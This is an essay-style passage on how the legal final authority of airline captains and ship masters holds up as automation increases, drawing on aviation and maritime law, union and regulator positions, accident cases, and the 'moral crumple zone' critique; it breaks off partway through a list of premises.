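# The final legal authority of pilots-in-command and ship masters under increasing automation

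## What final authority means for a pilot or a ship's master

Every airliner in flight has a pilot-in-command, normally the captain, and every merchant ship at sea has a master, usually called the ship's captain. Whoever holds either legal office has final authority over how the craft moves and is accountable for what happens to it, even while someone else has the controls. "Commander" here means either one.

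The legal offices of pilot-in-command and ship's master developed around a person on board who could see the weather, feel the craft respond and take the controls. Machines now do much of that work. Autopilots and flight computers fly most of an airline flight, ships steer themselves along programmed tracks, and drone pilots sit on the ground. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships that bears on whether a master can command from shore. People disagree about how much authority the commander still has. Some think it is still a real power, because a human can overrule the machine. Others think commanders still take the blame but no longer have control. A third group thinks the office can move ashore largely unchanged, and some proposals would transfer its duties to the operator, meaning the airline,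 drone company or shipping company that runs the craft.

All of these positions depend on some idea of what the law originally gave commanders. The law gave them several different things, at different times and in different documents.

### How one person came to be in charge

A medieval ship's master had less authority than a modern one. From about the thirteenth century, much of north-western Europe followed the Rolls of Oléron, a collection of sea judgments that grew up around the Atlantic wine trade. The Rolls required a master waiting in harbour to ask the crew about the weather and follow the majority's view. If he sailed against their advice and lost the ship, he had to pay for it. Before throwing cargo overboard in a storm, he had to consult the merchants travelling with it, and he could overrule them only by swearing afterwards, along with some of the crew, that it was done to save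 lives.

Over the following centuries, ships stopped polling their crews and command passed to one person, because owners could not direct ships from afar. If an owner in Bristol had a ship off Java, someone aboard had to be able to spend the owner's money, discipline the crew and decide where to go. States then began to regulate who could hold that position. Britain's Mercantile Marine Act of 1850, for instance, required the masters of foreign-going ships to hold certificates.

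The modern legal foundation for a master's command is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Article 94 gives each State jurisdiction over the ships that fly its flag and over their masters, officers and crews. The paragraph most relevant to command, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority quotes in its guidance, requires the flag State to ensure that every ship has a master in charge and that the master and officers are properly qualified. The rules on what the master may decide are in the safety treaties and national law, not in article 94, and *Responsibility and Accountability in Maritime Law* accordingly traces the master's responsibility mainly to the laws of the flag State.

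Air law developed later than maritime law and borrowed from it. The Paris Convention of 1919, the first general treaty on flying, required a certificate for an aircraft's "commanding officer" and listed that person separately from the pilots, much as a ship has both a master and a helmsman. The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced it and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes the world's aviation standards. The main text of the Chicago Convention does not set out the pilot's authority. It mentions the rules of the air only twice, according to *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Article 12 commits each State to make aircraft obey the rules and to prosecute people who break them. The detail is in Annex 2, which ICAO adopted in April 1948 and has amended 48 times since. In 1965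 ICAO added excerpts from the collision regulations for ships as guidance for airmen, then removed them two years later, according to the amendment list in *Annex 2* (2024).

### The texts in force for pilots

The shortest statement of the doctrine is section 91.3 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. It makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general operating rules for American aviation, as far as the emergency requires. The section's only other provision is that a pilot who has deviated must send a written report to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if asked.

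*The Pilot in Command and the FARS* (Speciale and Venhuizen, 2007) collects the rules on who is pilot in command when the cockpit holds more than one pilot. Under the general definition, the pilot in command has final authority and responsibility for the flight, has been designated before or during it, and holds the right ratings for the aircraft. An airline must put at least two pilots in the cockpit and name one of them as pilot in command. On smaller charter flights, the pilot the company names stays in command until the flight ends, even while another pilot is at the controls. In a 1977 case, the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, held that a flight instructor is in command of a lesson regardless of who is flying.

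ICAO's international version separates responsibility from authority. Under paragraph 2.3.1 of Annex 2, the pilot-in-command is responsible, "whether manipulating the controls or not", for operating the aircraft by the rules of the air, and may depart from those rules where safety makes it "absolutely necessary". The phrase about the controls fits a captain whose autopilot is flying as well as one whose copilot is flying, which is why so much of the later argument depends on it. Paragraph 2.4 gives the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". On an ordinary reading, "disposition" covers where the aircraft goes, whether it goes at all, and what becomes of it.

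Annex 2 applies directly over the high seas. Elsewhere it works through national rules, which Article 12 obliges States to keep as uniform as they can. The European Union did this with its Standardised European Rules of the Air, and Britain kept a copy when it left. The Law Commission identifies the two relevant British provisions. SERA.2010(a) has the same wording as Annex 2 on responsibility and on departing from the rules, and SERA.2015 covers final authority.

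The separate European and British regulation on air operations, number 965/2012, uses "commander" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the pilot-in-command of a commercial flight. The commander may give any commands needed for the safety of the aircraft and the people in it, and the operator must take reasonable steps to see that everyone on board obeys them.

### The texts in force for masters

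For ships, the central text is regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It appears under the heading "Master's discretion" in the official British print, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2007). The regulation forbids the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship "or any other person" from preventing or restricting any decision that the master, as a professional, judges necessary to keep people safe at sea and to protect the marine environment.

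This rule assumes that the master decides and forbids anyone else to interfere, so strictly it does not create the master's authority. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610*, the British regulator's guide to that chapter of SOLAS, summarises the rule in one line of a table: the master's discretion is "not to be compromised".

Governments adopted the regulation in IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004), as part of a package about rescue. They also agreed to help masters put rescued people ashore with as little further detour as possible, and told masters to treat those people humanely. The resolution deleted an older paragraph from the neighbouring regulation on safe navigation, and the changes took effect on 1 July 2006. Britain already had a similar ban in *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997), but it protected only decisions necessary for "the safe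 navigation of the ship". The 2004 wording also covers a decision to stop for people in the water to save their lives, even if the ship is in no danger.

The second maritime text covers the master's position within the company. Guidelines published by IMO (1989) gave the master "the overriding responsibility for the safe operation of the ship". Their successor, the International Safety Management Code or ISM Code, added authority to match that responsibility, on paper. Section 5.2 of IMO's *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (1993) gives the master "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions on safety and pollution prevention, and allows the master to call on the company for help.

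Under Section 5.2 of the Code, the Company must write the master's overriding authority into its safety management system, the set of documented procedures that governs the ship and the office. "The Company" is the Code's name for whoever has taken on the running of the ship. The master's authority therefore appears in a manual that the employer drafts. For example, the manual of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, an American research body that operates its own ships, calls the master's authority at sea "supreme and overriding".

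The Code began as a recommendation and became compulsory through SOLAS. According to a 2026 UK Government memorandum, it has applied since 2002 to all passenger ships, and to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards, on international voyages. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 336/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) extends the Code to many ships on domestic voyages and requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". It excludes warships, fishing vessels and cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage.

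### Four things under one name

Taken together, the texts give "final authority" four parts: a power to decide, permission to break rules in an emergency, protection from the operator's orders, and responsibility for the result.

| Text | Power to decide | Licence to break rules | Protection from the operator | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.3 | Final authority over the aircraft's operation | In an in-flight emergency needing immediate action | None stated | Direct, for the whole operation |
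| ICAO Annex 2 | Final authority over the aircraft's disposition | Where absolutely necessary for safety | None stated | For flying by the rules of the air |
| SOLAS V/34-1 | Taken for granted | None stated | Ban on interference by owner, charterer, company or anyone else | None stated |
| ISM Code 5.2 | Overriding authority on safety and pollution | None stated | Through the Company's own safety manual | For the same decisions |

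No text in the table covers every point. The two aviation texts give the pilot final authority but don't address what an airline may do to a pilot who uses it. SOLAS does nearly the reverse and mainly limits how a company may interfere with the master's decisions. Permission for ships to break rules comes instead from the collision regulations, where Rule 2 allows a departure from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

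The texts also differ on who judges whether the commander was right. V/34-1 protects a decision that is necessary "in the master's professional judgement", so the standard is the master's honest professional view, even if the owner disagrees about the risk. A pilot may break the rules of the air only when circumstances make it absolutely necessary. The Law Commission calls this a matter of "fact and degree", which means that somebody else can look at the facts later and reach a different answer. Section 91.3 is similar, since the pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot in trouble has wide freedom to act first but must accept a review afterwards. Most pilots would probably agree to that arrangement, but it protects them less than V/34-1 protects the master against the owner.

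Responsibility is the element with the fewest gaps, but it is not absolute. The American wording appears to impose strict liability, regardless of how much care the pilot took. Speciale and Venhuizen list three widely recognised exceptions, including a defence for pilots who reasonably relied on someone else. The Safety Board has also declined to hold flight instructors responsible for everything a student does. It refused to hold an instructor strictly liable when an experienced pilot on a check-out flight cut the power and braked without warning, with 300 feet of runway left, and the aircraft ended up in a cornfield. Prosecutors and civil courts make their own judgments about how far a commander's responsibility extends.

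Because the elements are separate, a change in technology can remove one without affecting the others. If flight-control software blocks a captain's input, the aircraft does not do what the captain commanded, but under Section 91.3 the captain is still the final authority and still directly responsible.

### Where the authority stops

Final authority had many exceptions long before automation, and pilots meet one of them, air traffic control, every day. In controlled airspace a flight proceeds on a clearance, which ICAO defines as authorization to proceed under conditions specified by a control unit, and the pilot must follow controllers' instructions. The pilot can request a different clearance and can deviate from one in an emergency. Even when the pilot is following a clearance, nothing in the rules of Annex 2 relieves the pilot-in-command of the duty to take whatever action will best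 avert a collision, including a manoeuvre advised by the aircraft's own collision-warning equipment. ICAO rearranged the text in 2006 to give that duty more emphasis.

Ships have a closer equivalent in the maritime pilot, a local expert who boards to guide a ship through a port or strait. In many places the ship must take one. The maritime pilot commonly gives the steering and engine orders, but under the international watchkeeping rules the master still has a duty to keep the ship safe. The master must therefore be ready to take over from someone who knows the channel far better, an awkward position much like supervising a capable machine. The Panama Canal is the well-known exception, where the canal's own pilot takes control of the ship's movement.

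States set a harder limit on this authority. A master can decide to pick up survivors, and no owner may forbid it, but the master needs a government's consent to land them. Under the 2004 amendments, the government responsible for the search and rescue region where the rescue takes place has the primary duty to see that survivors reach a place of safety. Flag States and port States check compliance with the ISM Code, and British law backs the Code with powers to detain ships and with criminal offences for owners, operators and masters. A detained ship must stay in port even if its master is sure it is fit to sail. Pilots are in much the same position over foreign territory, where the local State's rules prevail over Annex 2 if the two conflict.

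The operator's influence is the hardest to determine because so much of it comes before the voyage or flight begins. ICAO defines the pilot-in-command as the pilot designated by the operator, or by the owner in private flying. A pilot's final authority therefore depends on being chosen for the role, and the pilot holds it "while in command". American airline rules also make the captain and the aircraft dispatcher, an employee on the ground, jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. At sea, the paragraph of the ISM Code just before the one on overriding authority lists the duties the Company is to set for the master: carrying out company policy, motivating the crew to follow it, giving clear orders, checking that people meet the requirements, and reporting faults in the system to the office. In consecutive paragraphs, *Job Description Master* (2025), which a ferry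 company wrote for its captains, describes the master as the "ultimate authority on board", who may take any decision safety requires, and as the owner's direct representative, who must see that the owners' interests are protected.

Speciale and Venhuizen describe a flight in a twin-engine turboprop in which an employee flew while his employer, Thomas, worked the radios and read the checklists. The propellers struck the runway during a landing that the two abandoned at the last moment, when Thomas noticed that the wheels were not down. Thomas maintained that he had brought the employee along as pilot in command, but the employee testified that he had thought Thomas was in command. The Safety Board upheld a fifteen-day suspension of Thomas's licence for his own conduct and found it unnecessary to decide which of them had been in command.

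### A test for whether the authority is real

The law can give a commander the final say without ensuring that the commander can change the outcome. A workable test is to treat the authority as substantive if the commander has enough information, enough time, a technical means to change the outcome, and freedom to use that means without punishment. If any of these is missing, the authority is nominal for that decision, however strong the legal wording.

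No statute contains this test, but the law supports parts of it. Annex 2 requires the pilot-in-command to become familiar with all available information relevant to a flight before it begins. At sea, V/34-1 protects the master's freedom, and the emergency licences protect a commander from the State if the emergency was real. No law guarantees the commander enough time, and one hardly could. The texts on command do not guarantee a technical means of control either, because their drafters could assume that a cable connected the wheel or yoke to the surfaces that steered the ship or aircraft.

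"Without punishment" means that a commander who makes a defensible safety decision does not lose pay, promotion or the next contract over it. It does not protect reckless decisions. The line between this protection and ordinary accountability for poor judgement is blurry, and companies and courts will sometimes draw it in different places. All four conditions are also matters of degree, since a captain with eight seconds, for example, has more time than one with two.

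An airline captain at the gate in winter might think the weather is too bad to leave, a decision that involves no advanced automation.

Before departure, the captain's information is about as good as it ever gets. For any instrument flight, and for any flight that leaves the vicinity of the airport, ICAO requires a careful study of current weather reports and forecasts, with attention to fuel and to an alternative if the flight cannot go as planned. The captain can read the same charts as the company's office and can also look out of the window. Waiting an hour for an updated forecast costs money and frustrates people, but it endangers no one. To refuse to depart, the captain only has to leave the brakes on. This is a rare exercise of command that does not depend on the aircraft doing anything, since an aircraft parked at the gate is safe. Once airborne, a captain facing the same storm no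 longer has this option and has to find a way around it with fuel running down.

In some weather, the captain has no legal choice about whether to fly. Under the British rules that the Law Commission describes, the pilot-in-command may begin a take-off only if the aircraft is clear of any deposit, such as ice, that might affect its performance or handling. A captain who refuses to take off with ice on the wings is therefore doing what the law requires. The decision is harder in marginal cases, where the flight would be legal but the captain is still uneasy about it.

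The fourth condition decides this case. The airline cannot order the captain to take off, because the captain has final authority over the aircraft's disposition. But it can ask again, and it can ask what the other captains are doing. Because the airline, as operator, designates the pilot-in-command, it can in principle also replace this captain with another who reads the forecast differently. The flight then leaves, and the first captain's refusal has changed only who flies it. Neither section 91.3 nor Annex 2 prohibits any of this.

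On paper, a ship's master can refuse to leave harbour in a gale without polling the crew, as the Rolls of Oléron once required, and SOLAS regulation V/34-1 bars the owner and charterer from preventing or restricting that decision. It is much less clear whether later declining to renew the master's contract would count as restricting it, and the master would have trouble proving the connection. The International Group of P&I Clubs, the association of the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's merchant fleet, observes in its guidance that some masters use their overriding authority without hesitation while others "may be reluctant to, for fear of possible repercussions". It suggests that managers ashore tell masters in advance that the company will support them and that they will face no consequences for using the authority.

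## The case that command is still a real power

The organisations that represent pilots and shipmasters think the commander's final authority still determines what happens to an aircraft or a ship. They accept that machines do much of the routine work, but point to the rarer occasions when the plan no longer fits the situation and the commander can depart from it, refuse it or switch the machine off.

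*Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, an August 2025 concept paper from the European Cockpit Association, a Brussels-based pilots' body, partly describes the present and partly makes demands. It calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and lists overriding automation among the pilot's tasks. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where badly integrated automation sidelined the pilots' judgement, so the association evidently doesn't think pilots' authority is secure in every cockpit.

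The most exact statement of what pilots want is *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). IFALPA says pilots should have sole authority to choose the level of automation. They should also be able to undo any automatic change that affects the flight path, disengage a faulty system completely, and take control without "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association (ECA) argue that artificial intelligence must support pilots and never replace them.

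Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code*, a draft submission to the IMO from March 2025, takes the equivalent position for ships. MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship. The co-sponsors included the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and three non-governmental bodies: the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which unites seafarers' and other transport unions, and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners.

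Under the sponsors' proposed text, the master is responsible for safe operation at all times, whether people or software are running the ship. A ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at any moment, and a master who takes over remotely must first have time to become familiar with the ship. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. IMO's working groups had supported in principle the idea that one master could be responsible for several ships, but the sponsors wanted it examined only after the voluntary code was in place.

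IFSMA's *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026) highlights that, under the code as adopted, the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. Responsibility is only one of the four parts of final authority, though. The sponsors' chapter on manning and training makes the master answerable in every mode of operation but does not spell out a matching power to override the ship's systems.

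### Failures that nobody planned for

The associations' first argument is that designers write software and checklists for the failures they can imagine, but aircraft, ships and weather produce others. Following the plan in those cases may make matters worse, so someone has to notice that it no longer fits and be free to abandon it.

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, made this case in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a report that shaped much of the later debate. He cited the engine that blew apart on a United Airlines DC-10 near Sioux City in 1989, a cargo door that failed on a United 747 the same year, and an Aloha Airlines 737 whose fuselage tore open. No computer then in existence could cope with such varied emergencies in real time, and Billings suspected that none ever would. He thought people were good at picking out a signal from noise, reasoning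 under uncertainty and thinking abstractly.

Nobody can prove that a list of possible failures is complete, and that is as true now as it was in 1991. But the suspicion that only a human can improvise when something is missing from the list depends on what machines can do, and it is weaker now that software can reason about problems its makers never listed. The pilots' bodies now tend to argue from the burden of proof. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which IFALPA and ITF wrote with the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, for ICAO's 2025 Assembly, maintains that nobody has shown automated responses to be safer than two rested and well-trained pilots.

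People who argue that command is still a real power usually cite two flights. On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took over the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles. He started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the crew would have reached that item on the checklist. The controller offered a runway at LaGuardia and then one at Teterboro in New Jersey. Sullenberger turned down both and landed in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

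Sullenberger decided to give up on two runways while they still looked reachable. No system on the aircraft would have made that choice. The checklist for losing both engines was written for a failure at high altitude, with plenty of time for restarts, and the navigation computer could list airports but not a river. In simulator trials for the accident investigation, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway. When investigators added a 35-second delay for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, the attempt failed.

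The automation also helped in the last seconds, when the A320's envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within set limits, stopped the nose from rising far enough to stall the wings. A modern computer could also work out the glide distance faster than any captain. But it would choose the Hudson only if a programmer had listed rivers as landing places or if it had enough general judgement to think of landing on one.

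The crew of Qantas flight 32 had much more time and far more instructions. On 4 November 2010 an engine on the Airbus A380 burst minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board, and the fragments cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of fault messages, each with its own procedure, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. Several of these procedures involved rebalancing the fuel. Captain Richard de Crespigny and his crew decided not to transfer any more fuel, because they could not tell which parts of the fuel system were still intact.

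De Crespigny faced a harder choice on the runway, where fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. He kept the passengers on board until they could leave by stairs, instead of sending them down the emergency slides, the obvious response to a fire risk. He judged that they would be in greater danger sliding towards spilled fuel and a running engine than staying in their seats. Nobody was hurt. No automatic system on the A380 could have weighed those two dangers against each other.

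Five pilots were on that flight deck because two captains were aboard to carry out checks. By de Crespigny's account, his colleagues talked him out of an early plan to climb. The flight is good evidence for letting people depart from the procedure, but it supports having a well-staffed cockpit at least as much as having a single final authority.

### Someone who can refuse the company

The second argument is that an operator earns money when the craft moves and loses money when it waits, while the people on board bear the physical risk of a bad decision. Someone who shares that risk and can see the conditions therefore needs the right to refuse to proceed, and the operator must not be able to take that right away. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 and section 5.2 of the ISM Code already protect masters in this way, at least formally.

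This argument still holds as automation increases, because someone must choose what the software should aim for and how much margin it should leave, and that person usually works for the manufacturer or the operator. The European Cockpit Association worries about open and subtle pressure on pilots to put efficiency first. It wants legal protection for pilots who report safety concerns, and wants regulators to audit whether airlines respect a captain's authority. It also says that fear of blame for failures elsewhere in the system can make pilots hesitate.

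In practice the unions apply the argument mostly to crew numbers. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, describes removing a pilot as "slashing a safety net for a profit" in *Multiplying Engagement* (2026). The transport unions make the same argument on the ITF's campaign page *Safety Starts With 2* (November 2026), and warn that cuts in the cockpit would spread to cabin crew, ground staff and controllers.

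The unions have an economic interest in protecting jobs. That doesn't make them wrong about safety, but it is a reason to seek evidence from other sources. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA describe single-pilot cruising as an attempt to lower labour costs, yet they predict in the same paper that it would raise operators' costs. Both claims can be true if the airlines have miscalculated.

### Answerable only for what one commands

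The third argument is Billings's, and it is about fairness as well as safety. Billings started from the assumption that the pilot would go on bearing the ultimate responsibility for a flight. From this it followed, as an axiom, that the pilot must be in command. The rest of the scheme sets out what being in command requires:

- To command, the pilot must be involved, either by flying or by actively managing the people and machines that do.
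- To be involved, the pilot must be informed about the state and progress of the flight.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must be predictable, or the pilot will not recognise a failure.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too.
- Each must know what the other is trying to do.

Under this scheme, a small failure can deprive a captain of command. A captain may have a working switch that disconnects the autopilot, but if the display does not make clear that the autopilot has changed mode, the captain has no reason to press the switch and is not in command of what happens next. Billings listed accidents of roughly this kind, including that of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, whose automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. He wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*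 because he was concerned that growing complexity was isolating pilots from their aircraft, even though American regulations gave them what he called "essentially unlimited authority".

This argument is conditional. If pilots are responsible, designers must leave them in command, so it is hard to justify holding pilots responsible when a design does not. In slides from July 2020, human-factors specialists at the FAA wrote that if the pilot is responsible for safety, the design must let the pilot intervene, and asked, if not the pilot, "then who?" Billings's principles are therefore a good standard for judging a cockpit or a bridge, but they cannot show that any particular one meets it.

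### One pilot awake, one asleep

The best recent evidence on reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit comes from a study that the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The study examined whether extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, could be as safe as having two pilots at work throughout.

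*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how two pilots currently handle flight scenarios such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or a fuel leak, then examines what would change in each if one pilot were alone. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to test how a lone pilot coped with normal flight and with failures. In the concept tested, one pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

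The results were uncomfortable for the proposal:

| Problem | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | 80% of crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep |
| Waking up | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes |
| Incapacity | A fellow pilot notices subtle incapacitation in about 90 seconds on average; no single instrument can detect every form of it |
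| Cross-checking | One lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error stood until the other pilot came back |
| Physical needs | The lone pilot must stay strapped in and cannot go to the toilet |

The findings were mixed. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest period as without one, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment on sleep and fatigue had few participants. Manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they were developing to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The researchers expected no savings on crew costs unless regulators also lengthened the permitted duty hours.

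Rutten and colleagues concluded that a level of safety equivalent to that of today's cockpits "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not measure how much more dangerous flying with a lone pilot would be. The separate *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* gives only a first survey of the hazards of flying a whole trip with one pilot.

The study also did not test the captain's final authority. It compared one pilot with two, and a two-pilot crew could in principle exist without either having the last word. It does bear on whether a captain could use that authority. During some of the solo periods, the pilot-in-command would be asleep. Participants thought it unrealistic for a captain woken by an emergency to wait out a fixed recovery period, yet a captain who stepped in at once might be in no state to decide well. The captain would keep final authority throughout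 but might lack the information and time to use it.

EASA accepted the result and redirected its rule-making towards "Smart Cockpit" technology for use with two pilots, such as alertness monitoring and tools that reduce workload. It has not ruled out using such equipment to support smaller crews later, if the equipment first proves useful in ordinary two-pilot flying. The agency said the outcome was in line with expectations, but Dubois called it a change of heart in the *Aviation Week* article *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*.

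The unions have treated the stalling of plans for reduced-crew flying as a victory, with some justification. According to *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for ALPA, nobody put forward a paper supporting the idea at ICAO's 2025 Assembly, and 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA's president recalled earlier talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026, a plan that has stalled. The union credits its own advocacy, but the lack of a convincing safety case probably mattered too.

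Regulators were still moving in more than one direction in late 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was working towards AI requirements for particular fields of aviation. The same month, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance", according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported that by October the agency's administrator was supporting a search for another route to single-pilot flying in those jets. The FAA's decisions on these small jets set no precedent for airliners. In December the transport unions formally joined the pilots' campaign. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson,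 who chairs the federation's aviation section, argued that "one pilot means no backup".

### Selected rescues and commanders who cause disasters

Flight 1549 and Qantas 32 are famous because they ended well, so they are poor evidence about commanders in general. A fair count would also include every departure from plan that made things worse and every occasion when a machine caught a human mistake. Billings, though not hostile to pilots, regarded human error as the main cause of aircraft accidents and credited automatic ground-proximity warnings with a sharp fall in crashes into terrain. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA mention many incidents in which a second pilot was needed but give no count. Data on how often pilots step in are available and are better evidence than these two flights.

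Some commanders have also used their freedom disastrously. On 13 January 2012 Francesco Schettino, master of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, took the ship close to the Italian island of Giglio as a salute. The ship hit a rock, and 32 people died. Schettino waited more than an hour before ordering people to abandon ship, and left while others were still aboard. An Italian court sentenced him to 16 years in prison. Like Sullenberger, Schettino departed from the planned route on his own judgement, and nobody on the bridge stopped him in time.

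Defenders of command can correctly answer that V/34-1 never protected that decision, since a salute does nothing for safety. This only partly helps their case, because a master has the practical control to wreck a ship as well as to save it, and a court can judge how the master used that control only afterwards.

People often cite Germanwings flight 9525 alongside the *Costa Concordia*, but it is a different kind of case. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The captain was still the commander and was trying to get back in, but he could not use his final authority because he could not reach the controls.

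A task force led by EASA concluded that there was more room to improve pilots' medical checks than cockpit doors. EASA later warned in a safety bulletin that leaving any pilot alone in the cockpit can lead to long periods of unmonitored flight and possible loss of control, even with modern avionics. This warning supports the unions' case for keeping two people in the cockpit. The Germanwings crash is more awkward for their position on automation, because a system able to prevent it would have had to refuse the commands of a qualified pilot at the controls. IFALPA wants pilots to be able to override or disengage systems that affect the flight path. Billings's principle that machines should monitor people would not have been enough, since a warning would not have stopped Lubitz.

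Given these objections, the argument from unforeseen failures supports a narrower claim than its proponents usually make. The two rescues show that command in an automated aircraft is not always a formality. On two modern, highly automated airliners, the captain could depart from what the machine and the checklist offered, and doing so affected whether people lived. The rescues don't show that commanders do more good than harm, or that a human will always improvise better than software.

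The commercial argument is the strongest. It would still apply if software flew better than any captain, because the operator would still profit from a departure and influence how much risk the software accepted. Two pilots can check each other's work, but the airline can dismiss either one, so neither may be free to refuse it. The European Cockpit Association's proposals for protected reporting and audits of airlines address that problem more directly than the two-pilot campaign does.

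## The case that command has become responsibility without control

Critics of the modern cockpit agree with Billings that pilots should be held responsible only if designers leave them in command, but they think designers no longer do so. In their view, pilots kept all of the legal responsibility while machines took over most of the flying, so a commander now serves mainly as someone to blame.

### Autopilots in the courts

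Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang (2015) made the historical case for this view in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a working paper for Data & Society, a New York research institute. They followed automated flight from the first successful use of Lawrence Sperry's autopilot in 1913 to the airliners of the 2000s. They compared what the press promised about automation with what courts, regulators and accident investigators did when something went wrong.

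In 1947 a US military aircraft flew itself from Newfoundland to England on instructions from punched cards, and *Time* reported that the crew played cards and read books while "the Brain" was in control. Despite such press reports, when lawsuits over autopilot accidents began in the 1950s, the makers usually won.

| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta (1962) | An airliner hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot by knocking an unguarded switch | The autopilot's maker won, because its manual warned about the switch |
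| Nelson v. American Airlines (1968) | An autopilot fault caused a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger | An appeal court overturned a verdict for the airline and made it prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable |
| Klein v. United States (1975) | A small aircraft crashed in the wake of a jet | The court blamed the pilot, who had not engaged the autopilot |
| A case in Washington State (1981) | A pilot entered cloud without the autopilot and spiralled down | The court blamed the pilot |
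| Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft | An autopilot malfunctioned at the point where the pilot needed to disengage it | An appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer |

Elish and Hwang conclude that airlines, and especially pilots, are held accountable even though automation now dominates the work. They call the human operator a "liability sponge". They read the case law as making a pilot responsible under section 91.3 whether the pilot used the autopilot, left it off, misused it or acted on false information from it. A plaintiff can win against the manufacturer by proving a defect, but a crash usually destroys the evidence, and electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones.

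They found a similar habit among accident investigators. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off in 1934, the official probable cause was the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank. The same report noted that the pilot's supervisors had never worked out how much fuel the aircraft used and that the fuel gauge had not worked properly.

Five cases are weak evidence for a claim about decades of law, and not all of them support it. The pilots in Klein and in the Washington case were flying by hand, so they had plenty of control. In Nelson the defendant was the airline. The cases do show that courts applied existing law to autopilots without shifting much responsibility to the designers. They show less about whether that responsibility fell on the individual commander or on the commander's employer.

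### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, later turned this history into a general argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the human in an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The argument has five premises:

1. Designers, managers, regulators, software and the person at the controls all share control of a highly automated system.
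2. The person's remaining job is to watch for rare failures and step in at once. People do this badly, and long periods of watching erode the skills they would need.
3. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment. If it disconnects when it should and leaves the pilot the specified time to take over, it counts as having worked.
4. When an accident arises from the interaction between pilot and machine, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.
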